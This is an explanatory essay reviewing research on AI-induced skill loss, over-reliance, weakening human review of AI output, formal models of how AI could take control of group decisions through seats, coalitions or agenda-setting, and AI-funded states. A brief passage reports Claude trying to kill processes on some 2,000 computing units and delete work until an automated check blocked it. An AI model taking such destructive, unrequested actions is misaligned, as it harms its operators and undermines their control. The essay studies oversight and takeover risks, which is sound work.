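People chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect how they already differed from each other. The people who did best had access to the AI but didn't use it, so it probably didn't improve their skill with fractions.

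Participants in these experiments earned nothing extra for right answers, so someone who had just spent ten minutes typing "answer?" may not have felt like working out a three-step problem. Liu and colleagues consider this loss of persistence important because people who give up early get less practice. But it is different from losing the ability to do fractions, and it might disappear by the next morning.

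### Beginners who use AI to get the work done

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT-4, either as an ordinary chatbot or as a tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full solutions. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, there were four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

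Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. The tutor largely removed this harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that it did not produce a clear gain on the exam. The students who used it therefore learned about as much as they would have from their books.

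Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. They had not finished the tasks significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

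The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Fixing errors seems to be how people learn to recognise them. Losing that skill is worrying because someone supervising an AI that writes code needs it more than the ability to type code quickly.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people working and grouped them by how they used the AI. The groups that asked it to explain things, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, while those that let it write or repair their code averaged 24% to 39%. Each group had only two to seven people, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern fits what Liu and colleagues found about hints.

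*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a widely discussed 2025 MIT study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues, deserves less weight. Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software developer Goedecke compares the MIT study's design to Shen and Tamkin's and complains that people treat such papers as proof that AI makes them "slower and dumber". His complaint is fair in one respect, because someone who lets a chatbot write an essay and remembers little of it has missed a chance to learn but may still write as well as before.

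In the most recent programming experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game with either an agent that edits code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built a better game in less time but understood their own code much less well. Beginners with the agent handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students, so a teacher or employer who looked only at the code could not have told them apart.

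The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from a more complete game. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

### When AI helps people learn

Several trials from 2026 found the opposite, including one with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays the following week, again without AI.

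Most of these students used ChatGPT to explain things, and only 9% of the AI users relied on it mainly to do the work for them. That group handed in good essays on the first day but had no advantage a week later.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 7,200 students. University teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them immediately and which got them a term later. On exams taken without AI, students in classes with the tools improved by 0.32 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from very small to nearly twice this estimate.

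Most of the teachers required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. This may be why the tools worked, but the teachers also built practice exams, role-play exercises and much else, and the trial was too small to separate the effects of each. The teachers also knew their students and wanted the tools to succeed, so a university that bought one chatbot for everyone might get a different result.

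AI can also teach well when it plans the lessons itself. *StudentBench* (2026) assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised responding to others with empathy while the AI assessed and coached them but never did the task for them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect.

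Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which senior patent lawyers, after working with AI, drafted better on their own, while junior lawyers did not. A senior lawyer can probably tell which of the AI's suggestions are worth learning from.

These results are easier to reconcile with the harmful ones if we separate how much people learn in an hour from how many hours they study. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, but students at home can stop when they finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial mathematics platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and found that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The students were not assigned to use AI, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial would give, but it covers a long period of ordinary use.

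Suppose AI helps a student learn 20% more per hour, but she studies 30% fewer hours. She then learns 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times as much as before, or 16% less in total.

### Accepting wrong answers

People can also fail to use abilities they still have. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles based on a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some could choose to consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

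People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when they had made a mistake. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any checking. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps thinking about the problem.

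People were more likely to follow the AI's mistakes if they trusted AI more, scored lower on a test of reasoning ability, or enjoyed hard thinking less. In the third experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This made people more accurate overall, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their scores.

Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is right with probability *p*, and people go on using it as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy changes by

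25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15 percentage points.

People therefore gain on average whenever the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time, and they gain 21 points when it is right 90% of the time. Someone who knows this and has a hundred puzzles to solve could reasonably stop checking its answers.

The danger is greater when mistakes are concentrated in cases that matter, like the children's scans in the hospital from the first section. A doctor who has learned from thousands of adult scans that checking wastes time probably won't check more carefully when the patient is six. Her extra confidence also makes her less likely to ask a colleague.

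### Practising without the machine

Pilots faced this problem long before doctors did. Fortune mentions earlier evidence that aviation professionals relied too much on automation, at the expense of safety. Airlines regularly send pilots back to simulators to practice handling failures they may never face in flight, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. These measures are a useful precedent for scheduled practice, but they are weaker evidence of how much practice people need, because airlines have also made many other changes to improve safety.

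A hospital could copy the airlines by setting aside days when doctors work without AI. The Polish centres were already doing something similar, since doctors did 47% of the examinations in the second period with the AI switched off. If AI did cause the fall in detection, then working without it in almost half of examinations was not enough to prevent the fall.

The doctors may have lacked feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually has no way of knowing, whereas a pilot who lands badly in a simulator finds out at once and an instructor makes her try again.

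Days without AI also put patients at risk. If doctors at the example hospital read a tenth of its 50,000 yearly scans alone, they make about 300 more mistakes a year. The hospital could avoid most of these by having the doctor write down her own reading before she sees the AI's. She would get practice and immediate feedback, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. This would take about 167 hours a year at two minutes for each of those 5,000 scans, or roughly a month of one doctor's time.

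It is unclear how quickly people regain a lost skill. None of the researchers who found a loss tested whether people recovered after a period of unaided practice. Someone with 28 years of experience would probably regain the skill much faster than a beginner could learn it.

### Making AI less convenient on purpose

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argues for "strategic friction". She wants designers to build in steps at which a person has to get involved before the work can continue. Technology companies usually try to remove every obstacle for the user, but Mitchell thinks a few obstacles can help people notice problems they would otherwise overlook and keep the skills they need to fix them.

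Bastani and colleagues' trial is the most direct test of this idea for learning, since two groups of students used GPT-4 but only one could get full solutions from it. Withholding the solutions removed most of the harm. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance on wrong answers. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying the same technique with doctors.

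Requiring people to approve an AI's work with a click is probably not enough to make them think about it. Balepur and colleagues' agent showed students every change it proposed and let them accept or reject it. Students who automatically accepted changes understood their code less well. Workplaces that ask employees to approve an AI's output may have the same problem. Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's is harder to do without thinking.

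In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who let the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes. Those who used it in ways that preserved their learning took 22 to 24 minutes, about the same as the 23 minutes people needed without AI. For beginners, AI may save time largely by letting them skip the learning. An employer who wants skilled staff in five years would accept the slower work, but one who has to meet a deadline on Friday might not. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to push employers towards the faster option.

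Users may not like friction either. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agents for being quick and easy, despite reporting that they understood less. But some students in Li and colleagues' trial appreciated a tool that gave hints instead of answers, so people may accept friction more readily when their goal is to learn. Friction can also be hard to build into a tool. One teacher rewrote the AI's instructions several times, and it still gave away answers to discussion questions.

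### From one person's skills to everyone's

Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a university term, and nobody has followed people through whole careers with AI. Each experiment measured one kind of task, and they used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer agents leave their users less to do, so Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more, but better models may also make better tutors.

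Even if many people suffered a large, lasting loss of skill, humanity would not necessarily lose the ability. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now, but books and some teachers still exist, and a navy that needed the skill could train people in it. Humanity keeps an ability as long as enough people can still do the work, or teach it, when others need them.

The results for beginners are therefore more troubling than those for experienced doctors. Suppose a career in medicine lasts 30 years, equal numbers of doctors retire each year, and from now on every new doctor trains with AI and never learns to work without it. A third of doctors would be dependent on AI after 10 years, two thirds after 20, and all of them after 30, leaving nobody to teach the skill. If the AI worked well, patients might not notice the change as it happened.

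None of the trials comes close to showing that this will happen, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that schools can prevent it if they choose their tools carefully. But a hospital or university would detect a decline early only by regularly testing people without AI, much as Critch and Krueger propose for whole populations. Exam results from students who can use AI would not reveal it, since in Bastani and colleagues' trial the students who learned least had done very well in practice sessions with AI.

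## Who decides when a person only approves?

A doctor can keep all her skill and still lose control of a diagnosis if she has only forty seconds to approve the AI's reading. Detecting this loss of control requires measuring who can actually decide the outcome, and the research organisation RAND has published a mathematical model for doing so.

### Counting the groups that can win

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. It starts from the decisive coalition, a group of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would leave it unable to settle the outcome.

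One proposal is to measure the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It would also measure the size of the minimal coalitions, which need every member to remain decisive, and their mix of people and AI systems.

Suppose a hospital board has five members and decides by majority vote. Any three members can pass a proposal, so the board has 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 minimal coalitions, each made up entirely of humans.

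If the board gives two of the five seats to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions. Only one is all human, because only three people are left. Six contain two people and one AI system, and three contain one person and both AI systems.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
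| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat makes the biggest difference, since it removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI seats, people still have a majority on the board, but all three must agree to pass anything that both AI systems oppose.

The position is worse if the two AI systems run the same model and always vote together. Suppose each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair loses only when all three people oppose it, which happens one time in eight. The pair is therefore on the winning side in 87.5% of votes, and each person in 62.5%, down from about 69% on the all-human board. Real board members do not vote at random, but the example shows why it matters whether AI systems come from the same supplier.

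### Fewer people, or more AI

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce people's collective control. In one of them, "human disenfranchisement", fewer people take part in the decision. If the board abolishes two seats because AI now does those members' analysis, any two of the remaining three members can win a vote, which used to take three. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three. The remaining members are all human, so someone who looked only at the mix of people and AI would miss this change.

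In "AI enfranchisement", AI systems join the groups that decide, as they did when they took two seats on the board. This time the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, and only their mix of humans and AI systems changes.

An ordinary office rule can give an AI system something like a vote, even though few boards will formally give one a seat. If a large payment needs approval from either two managers or one manager and the fraud-detection system, the system can take the place of the second manager.

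### Setting the agenda

The remaining route is agenda control, which the hospital's AI had when it chose which scans the consultant saw. An old puzzle in social choice theory shows that control over the order of votes can be powerful too. Suppose three board members can afford only one of a scanner, more nurses or a new ward.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
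| Ann | Scanner | Nurses | Ward |
| Ben | Nurses | Ward | Scanner |
| Cara | Ward | Scanner | Nurses |

Ann and Cara prefer the scanner to the nurses, Ann and Ben prefer the nurses to the ward, and Ben and Cara prefer the ward to the scanner. Every option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on the order:

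- Scanner against nurses first: the scanner wins, then loses to the ward.
- Nurses against ward first: the nurses win, then lose to the scanner.
- Ward against scanner first: the ward wins, then loses to the nurses.

The option introduced last wins. An AI system that draws up the agenda could therefore produce any of the three results without casting a vote, and the minutes would record that three people voted freely. Tactical voting changes the winner, but the order of the votes still determines the result. In the first case, Ann could vote for the nurses to keep out the ward, which she likes least, and the nurses would win.

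Preferences often don't form a circle. If one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, it wins whatever order the votes are taken in, but an AI system can still change the result by leaving that option off the list. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people would not know about the options they never saw.

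### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consisted of three AI systems, people could keep their seats on the board and vote at every meeting without affecting any decision.

The coalition could also be one human dictator, which is closer to the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. It could even be harmless, as on a board of five that requires unanimity, where the only minimal coalition is all five members. Anyone who uses the end state as a warning therefore has to check both how many coalitions there are and who belongs to them.

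The counting also doesn't prove that the loss would be permanent. Boudreaux gives separate reasons to expect a permanent loss, such as how hard it would be to remove AI from many institutions at once.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to evaluate AI systems. It treats a deployed system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one decision, so researchers can judge it by the standards they use for voting rules. On this approach, an AI system could settle a question and still be under collective control if people's preferences determined its output. The paper presents its framework as a first step.

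### When advice works like a vote

Counting coalitions also misses the influence of an adviser whom everyone obeys. If the board always follows its AI's recommendation, all ten minimal coalitions still consist only of people. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

A low override rate is hard to interpret by itself. People may agree with the AI because they have stopped checking, or because it is usually right. Researchers can separate these explanations by planting mistakes and seeing whether anyone notices.

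Automation bias, which people have shown with older machines, is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, recounts a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, while people without the aid missed 3%. The post also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for rare failures, although people who seldom do the work are poorly prepared to take over.

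### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, the agent used to ask users to approve its commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The company then hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command.

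Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is only part of the explanation, since testers missed about five in six even early in a session.

According to Anthropic's figures, testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

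These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company used them to justify making automatic approval the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the sessions.

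People were much less passive when Claude presented a whole plan, and rejected it 39% of the time. A user can compare a plan with what she wants, but may not understand what a particular command does. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people should supervise at a higher level. But rejecting a plan you dislike is easier than recognising a dangerous one, and the experiment planted dangers only in individual commands.

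An earlier Anthropic study found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes users who stop approving each step but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to more than 40% among experienced ones, while the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users evidently still pay attention, but these rates do not measure how many dangerous actions they miss.

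### Who reads the code?

Software companies keep records of who checked each change to a program, so researchers can track how human review weakens over time. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests.

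They reached the target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

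These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests had roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests before the target, 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were about 310, of which roughly 99 had none. People were reviewing more code than before, but the number of changes that went through without human review had grown about nine times.

Yet the software did not obviously get worse. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. The automated reviewers may have done the job well enough, or many human reviews may never have caught much. Damage may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues could not measure outages or whether the code had become harder to maintain. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may change more slowly.

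*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that individual reviewers also become less critical as they review more code by AI agents. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code in open-source projects. These reviewers approved 27.9% of it in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while writing 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved, which would make higher approval reasonable.

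Some evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites research finding that many AI-written changes get no review at all. Both findings can be true if people examine some changes closely and approve the rest without review. That could be a sensible use of their time if they choose the right changes to examine. *On Autopilot?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. When people used AI to contribute to open-source projects, developers with little responsibility for the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The paper suggests that many of these changes may have been easy.

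### Decisions people hand over in private

A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband does so by choice, and nobody else has to approve what she does next. But the AI may have written the message she sends him. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and outside colleagues, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

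The study measured the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments that are not the user's own, and actions that do not reflect the user's values. Severe potential for each was rare, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. It was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

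Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in a sample of 1.5 million, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, or about 270, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The true figures could be higher, because the researchers saw only single conversations and a user who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. The ratings also came from Claude models, although over 95% were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. All the data come from one company's users.

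Users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations. Training an AI on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour that weakens users' control. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why. The increase may only reflect a change in who gave feedback.

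### Who could have overruled the system?

The Dutch government used automated systems to check welfare benefits with little human involvement. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* reports that this led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Officials and ministers had the authority to overrule the system throughout, but the families, who had the best evidence that it was wrong, did not. The case shows that people can lose effective control to fairly simple systems, far less capable than AGI, and that a democracy can still hold someone responsible afterwards.

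AI companies are handing more of their own research to their models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company says that humans supervise this work, and it used its own models to rate who was leading. Its researchers can reject Claude's results, and its executives can stop the work. The 26% figure does not show how often they do either, or whether they would recognise a bad result.

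Almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode, according to staff quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, so people there rarely approve each step. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 computing units and to delete work, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check blocked the commands. A user could have blocked them too, but the testers' results suggest that many would have clicked "approve".

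Public records give a rough picture of review elsewhere in the industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the code's author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate for AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among a heavily automated group that the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Companies keep their most important code private, so these figures may not reflect how they check it.

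### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include decisions about jobs, loans and welfare benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

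These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 14 is better than requiring only a signature, because it covers what the overseer can understand and do. Its weakness is that an overseer who can overrule a system may not notice when to do so. Anthropic's testers could all have blocked the dangerous command with one click. A regulator could address this weakness by requiring companies to plant mistakes and report how many their overseers catch.

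Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that existing rules deal mainly with harm to individuals and particular uses of AI, and offer little protection when whole institutions change. An agency could log every decision and still make too many for any court or auditor to examine. A government that buys an AI system also adopts the rules its developer trained into it, so some choices about values pass from elected officials to the company. An overseer who checks one case at a time would not notice either problem.

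### Minimum numbers of people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military action and critical infrastructure. The five-member board, for example, could require at least two people in every decisive coalition. With two AI seats, this would block the three coalitions made up of both AI systems and one person.

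Such a threshold would work well against the open replacement of people, but much less well against agenda control or habitual approval. A board with five human members meets any threshold, even if an AI chooses its options and nobody reads the papers. Thresholds therefore need to be combined with tests of what the people actually contribute.

Those tests barely exist. Moon and Boudreaux point out that developers test new models for dangerous abilities but not for their effect on how groups of people make decisions. RAND is now developing "agency audits" to test for that effect. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support a user's capacity to shape her own future, and its results suggest that training an assistant to follow instructions can conflict with that goal. But the benchmark examines conversations with one user, so it would not detect that a hospital board had lost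 control of its budget.

### When a human check helps

A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes, but she can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers she corrects, and *f* the share of right answers she spoils. Her review changes accuracy by

*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*.

In the hospital example, the AI gets 4 in 100 adult scans wrong. If the doctor corrects half of those mistakes but wrongly changes 3% of the correct readings, she prevents 2 mistakes per 100 scans and adds about 2.9. Patients would be better off without her review. To reduce the number of mistakes, she would have to be more than 24 times as likely to correct a wrong reading as to change a right one.

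The AI misreads 30 in 100 children's scans. The same doctor, with the same habits, would prevent 15 mistakes per 100 scans and add about 2. The hospital should therefore have her review the scans of children and any other patients for whom it knows the AI is unreliable. As AI improves, reviewing everything will tend to help less, but looking for the groups it still fails will remain valuable.

The balance also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Stopping a harmless command wastes a minute, while approving the wrong one might destroy a company's database. When the possible damage is that large, a check can be worthwhile despite many false alarms. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, even with auto mode on.

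A reviewer needs something to add, such as information the AI lacks or a judgment she formed before seeing its answer. She also needs time and the power to change the outcome without being punished for the delay. If she has none of these, her approval mainly determines whom to blame. The blog post on rubber stamps summarises a 2022 study in which Ben Green examined 41 policies for human oversight of algorithms and concluded that such oversight often shifts responsibility onto the person who clicked "confirm". The post also cites research by DORA, a long-running study of software teams, which found that approval by outside committees slowed changes without making systems more stable.

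A consultant who has forty seconds per scan would probably take the blame for a missed tumour, although the managers who set that pace had more control over the outcome than she did. If the hospital regularly planted errors and held those managers responsible for how many its doctors caught, they would have a reason to give her more time or stop pretending that she was checking the scans.

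## Would the holders of AI still answer to everyone else?

The managers who set the consultant's pace also have to answer to other people. Patients can go to another hospital, doctors can resign, and voters can punish the ministers who fund the hospital. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people largely because they need those people, these threats would lose much of their force once AI did the doctors' work and most patients had lost their wages.

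Whole countries could face the same problem. People's power over those who own and command AI would depend on what people could still withhold from them, and on how many owners and commanders there were.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the same idea to public spending. A state that lives on income tax earns more when its citizens are healthy and skilled, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts.

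If a government got most of its revenue from AI companies, a new school would no longer pay for itself, and the government would lose its incentive to build one. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. They accept that parents might well still want human teachers, but argue that nobody with money would have an incentive to fund the school.

They also expect money to buy much more than it does now. A rich person who wants something difficult done has to find talented people, which is hard for anyone without talent in the same field, and the best people often care more about their work than about the pay. An AI mathematician would do whatever its owner paid for, and the owner could copy it. Influence would therefore shift from people without capital to people who have it, and those without it would have few ways to acquire it.

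Drago and Laine accept that states also began to treat people better because of Enlightenment ideas and because richer societies could afford to. AI would make societies richer still. But they claim that self-interest played a larger part than most people realise.

A government could lose its stake in its citizens without anyone in it becoming more selfish. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national output that a government can collect by taxing labour:

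(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and ε measures how strongly the taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, to take a simple case, the ceiling falls like this:

| Share of income going to capital | Most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| 40% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 4.8% |

In the case shown in the bottom row of the table, even a government devoted to its people could not fund itself from income tax. It would have to tax capital, and would then depend on the companies that owned the capital.

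### What oil did to democracy

Some governments already live on income that takes few workers to produce, and oil is the main example. Political scientists call these governments rentier states. Kulveit told CBS News that such states tend to be authoritarian.

The best-known test of this idea is Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). It compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less of a say, and that these rulers can also afford more soldiers and police. Oil wealth may also fail to bring the education and specialised jobs that help people to organise.

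Comparing countries with one another can mislead, because a country may have been authoritarian long before anyone drilled there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on its resources. Generally the countries did not, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

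Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered in 2014 that the long series mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and Andersen and Ross argued that oil did make a move to democracy less likely after that. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. This matters for AI because private companies now collect the money from it.

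Together, these studies support the claim that oil money can help existing autocrats stay in power. They give much less support to the idea that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway is the usual example. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. It put its oil income into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine think few countries could copy this. But the countries that host most of the leading AI companies include some old democracies, and for them Norway is at least as relevant a comparison as Saudi Arabia.

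People can also do well under a ruler they cannot remove. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers decide how much to share according to the threats they face. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south, so he had a strong reason to win people over. A ruler with an army of AI systems might never have such a reason.

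### How AI income differs from oil income

Oil and AI could both produce large profits for a few owners who employ few people, but they differ in other ways that matter for democracy.

| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the income first? | Often a company the state owns | Mostly private companies |
| How many people does it replace? | Few, since the state still needs officials and soldiers | Potentially officials and soldiers too |
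| Does it run out? | Yes | No, and it keeps improving |
| Can the owner move it? | No, the oilfield stays where it is | Companies can move profits, and models can run abroad |
| Can a rival copy it? | No | Often, after some delay |

Drago and Laine emphasise the second and third rows. An oil state has some reason to educate people for other work, because its wells will eventually run dry, but a state funded by AI might have no such reason.

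The factor in the last row of the table would weaken the holders of AI. Oil makes its owners rich because others cannot make more of it. If several companies sell equally good AI, they have to cut their prices, and their customers benefit. The profits would then go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as chips, electricity or land. Drago and Laine agree that landlords and energy companies could do very well. People without property would still be in a weak position, but many more owners would share power than under a monopoly on AI.

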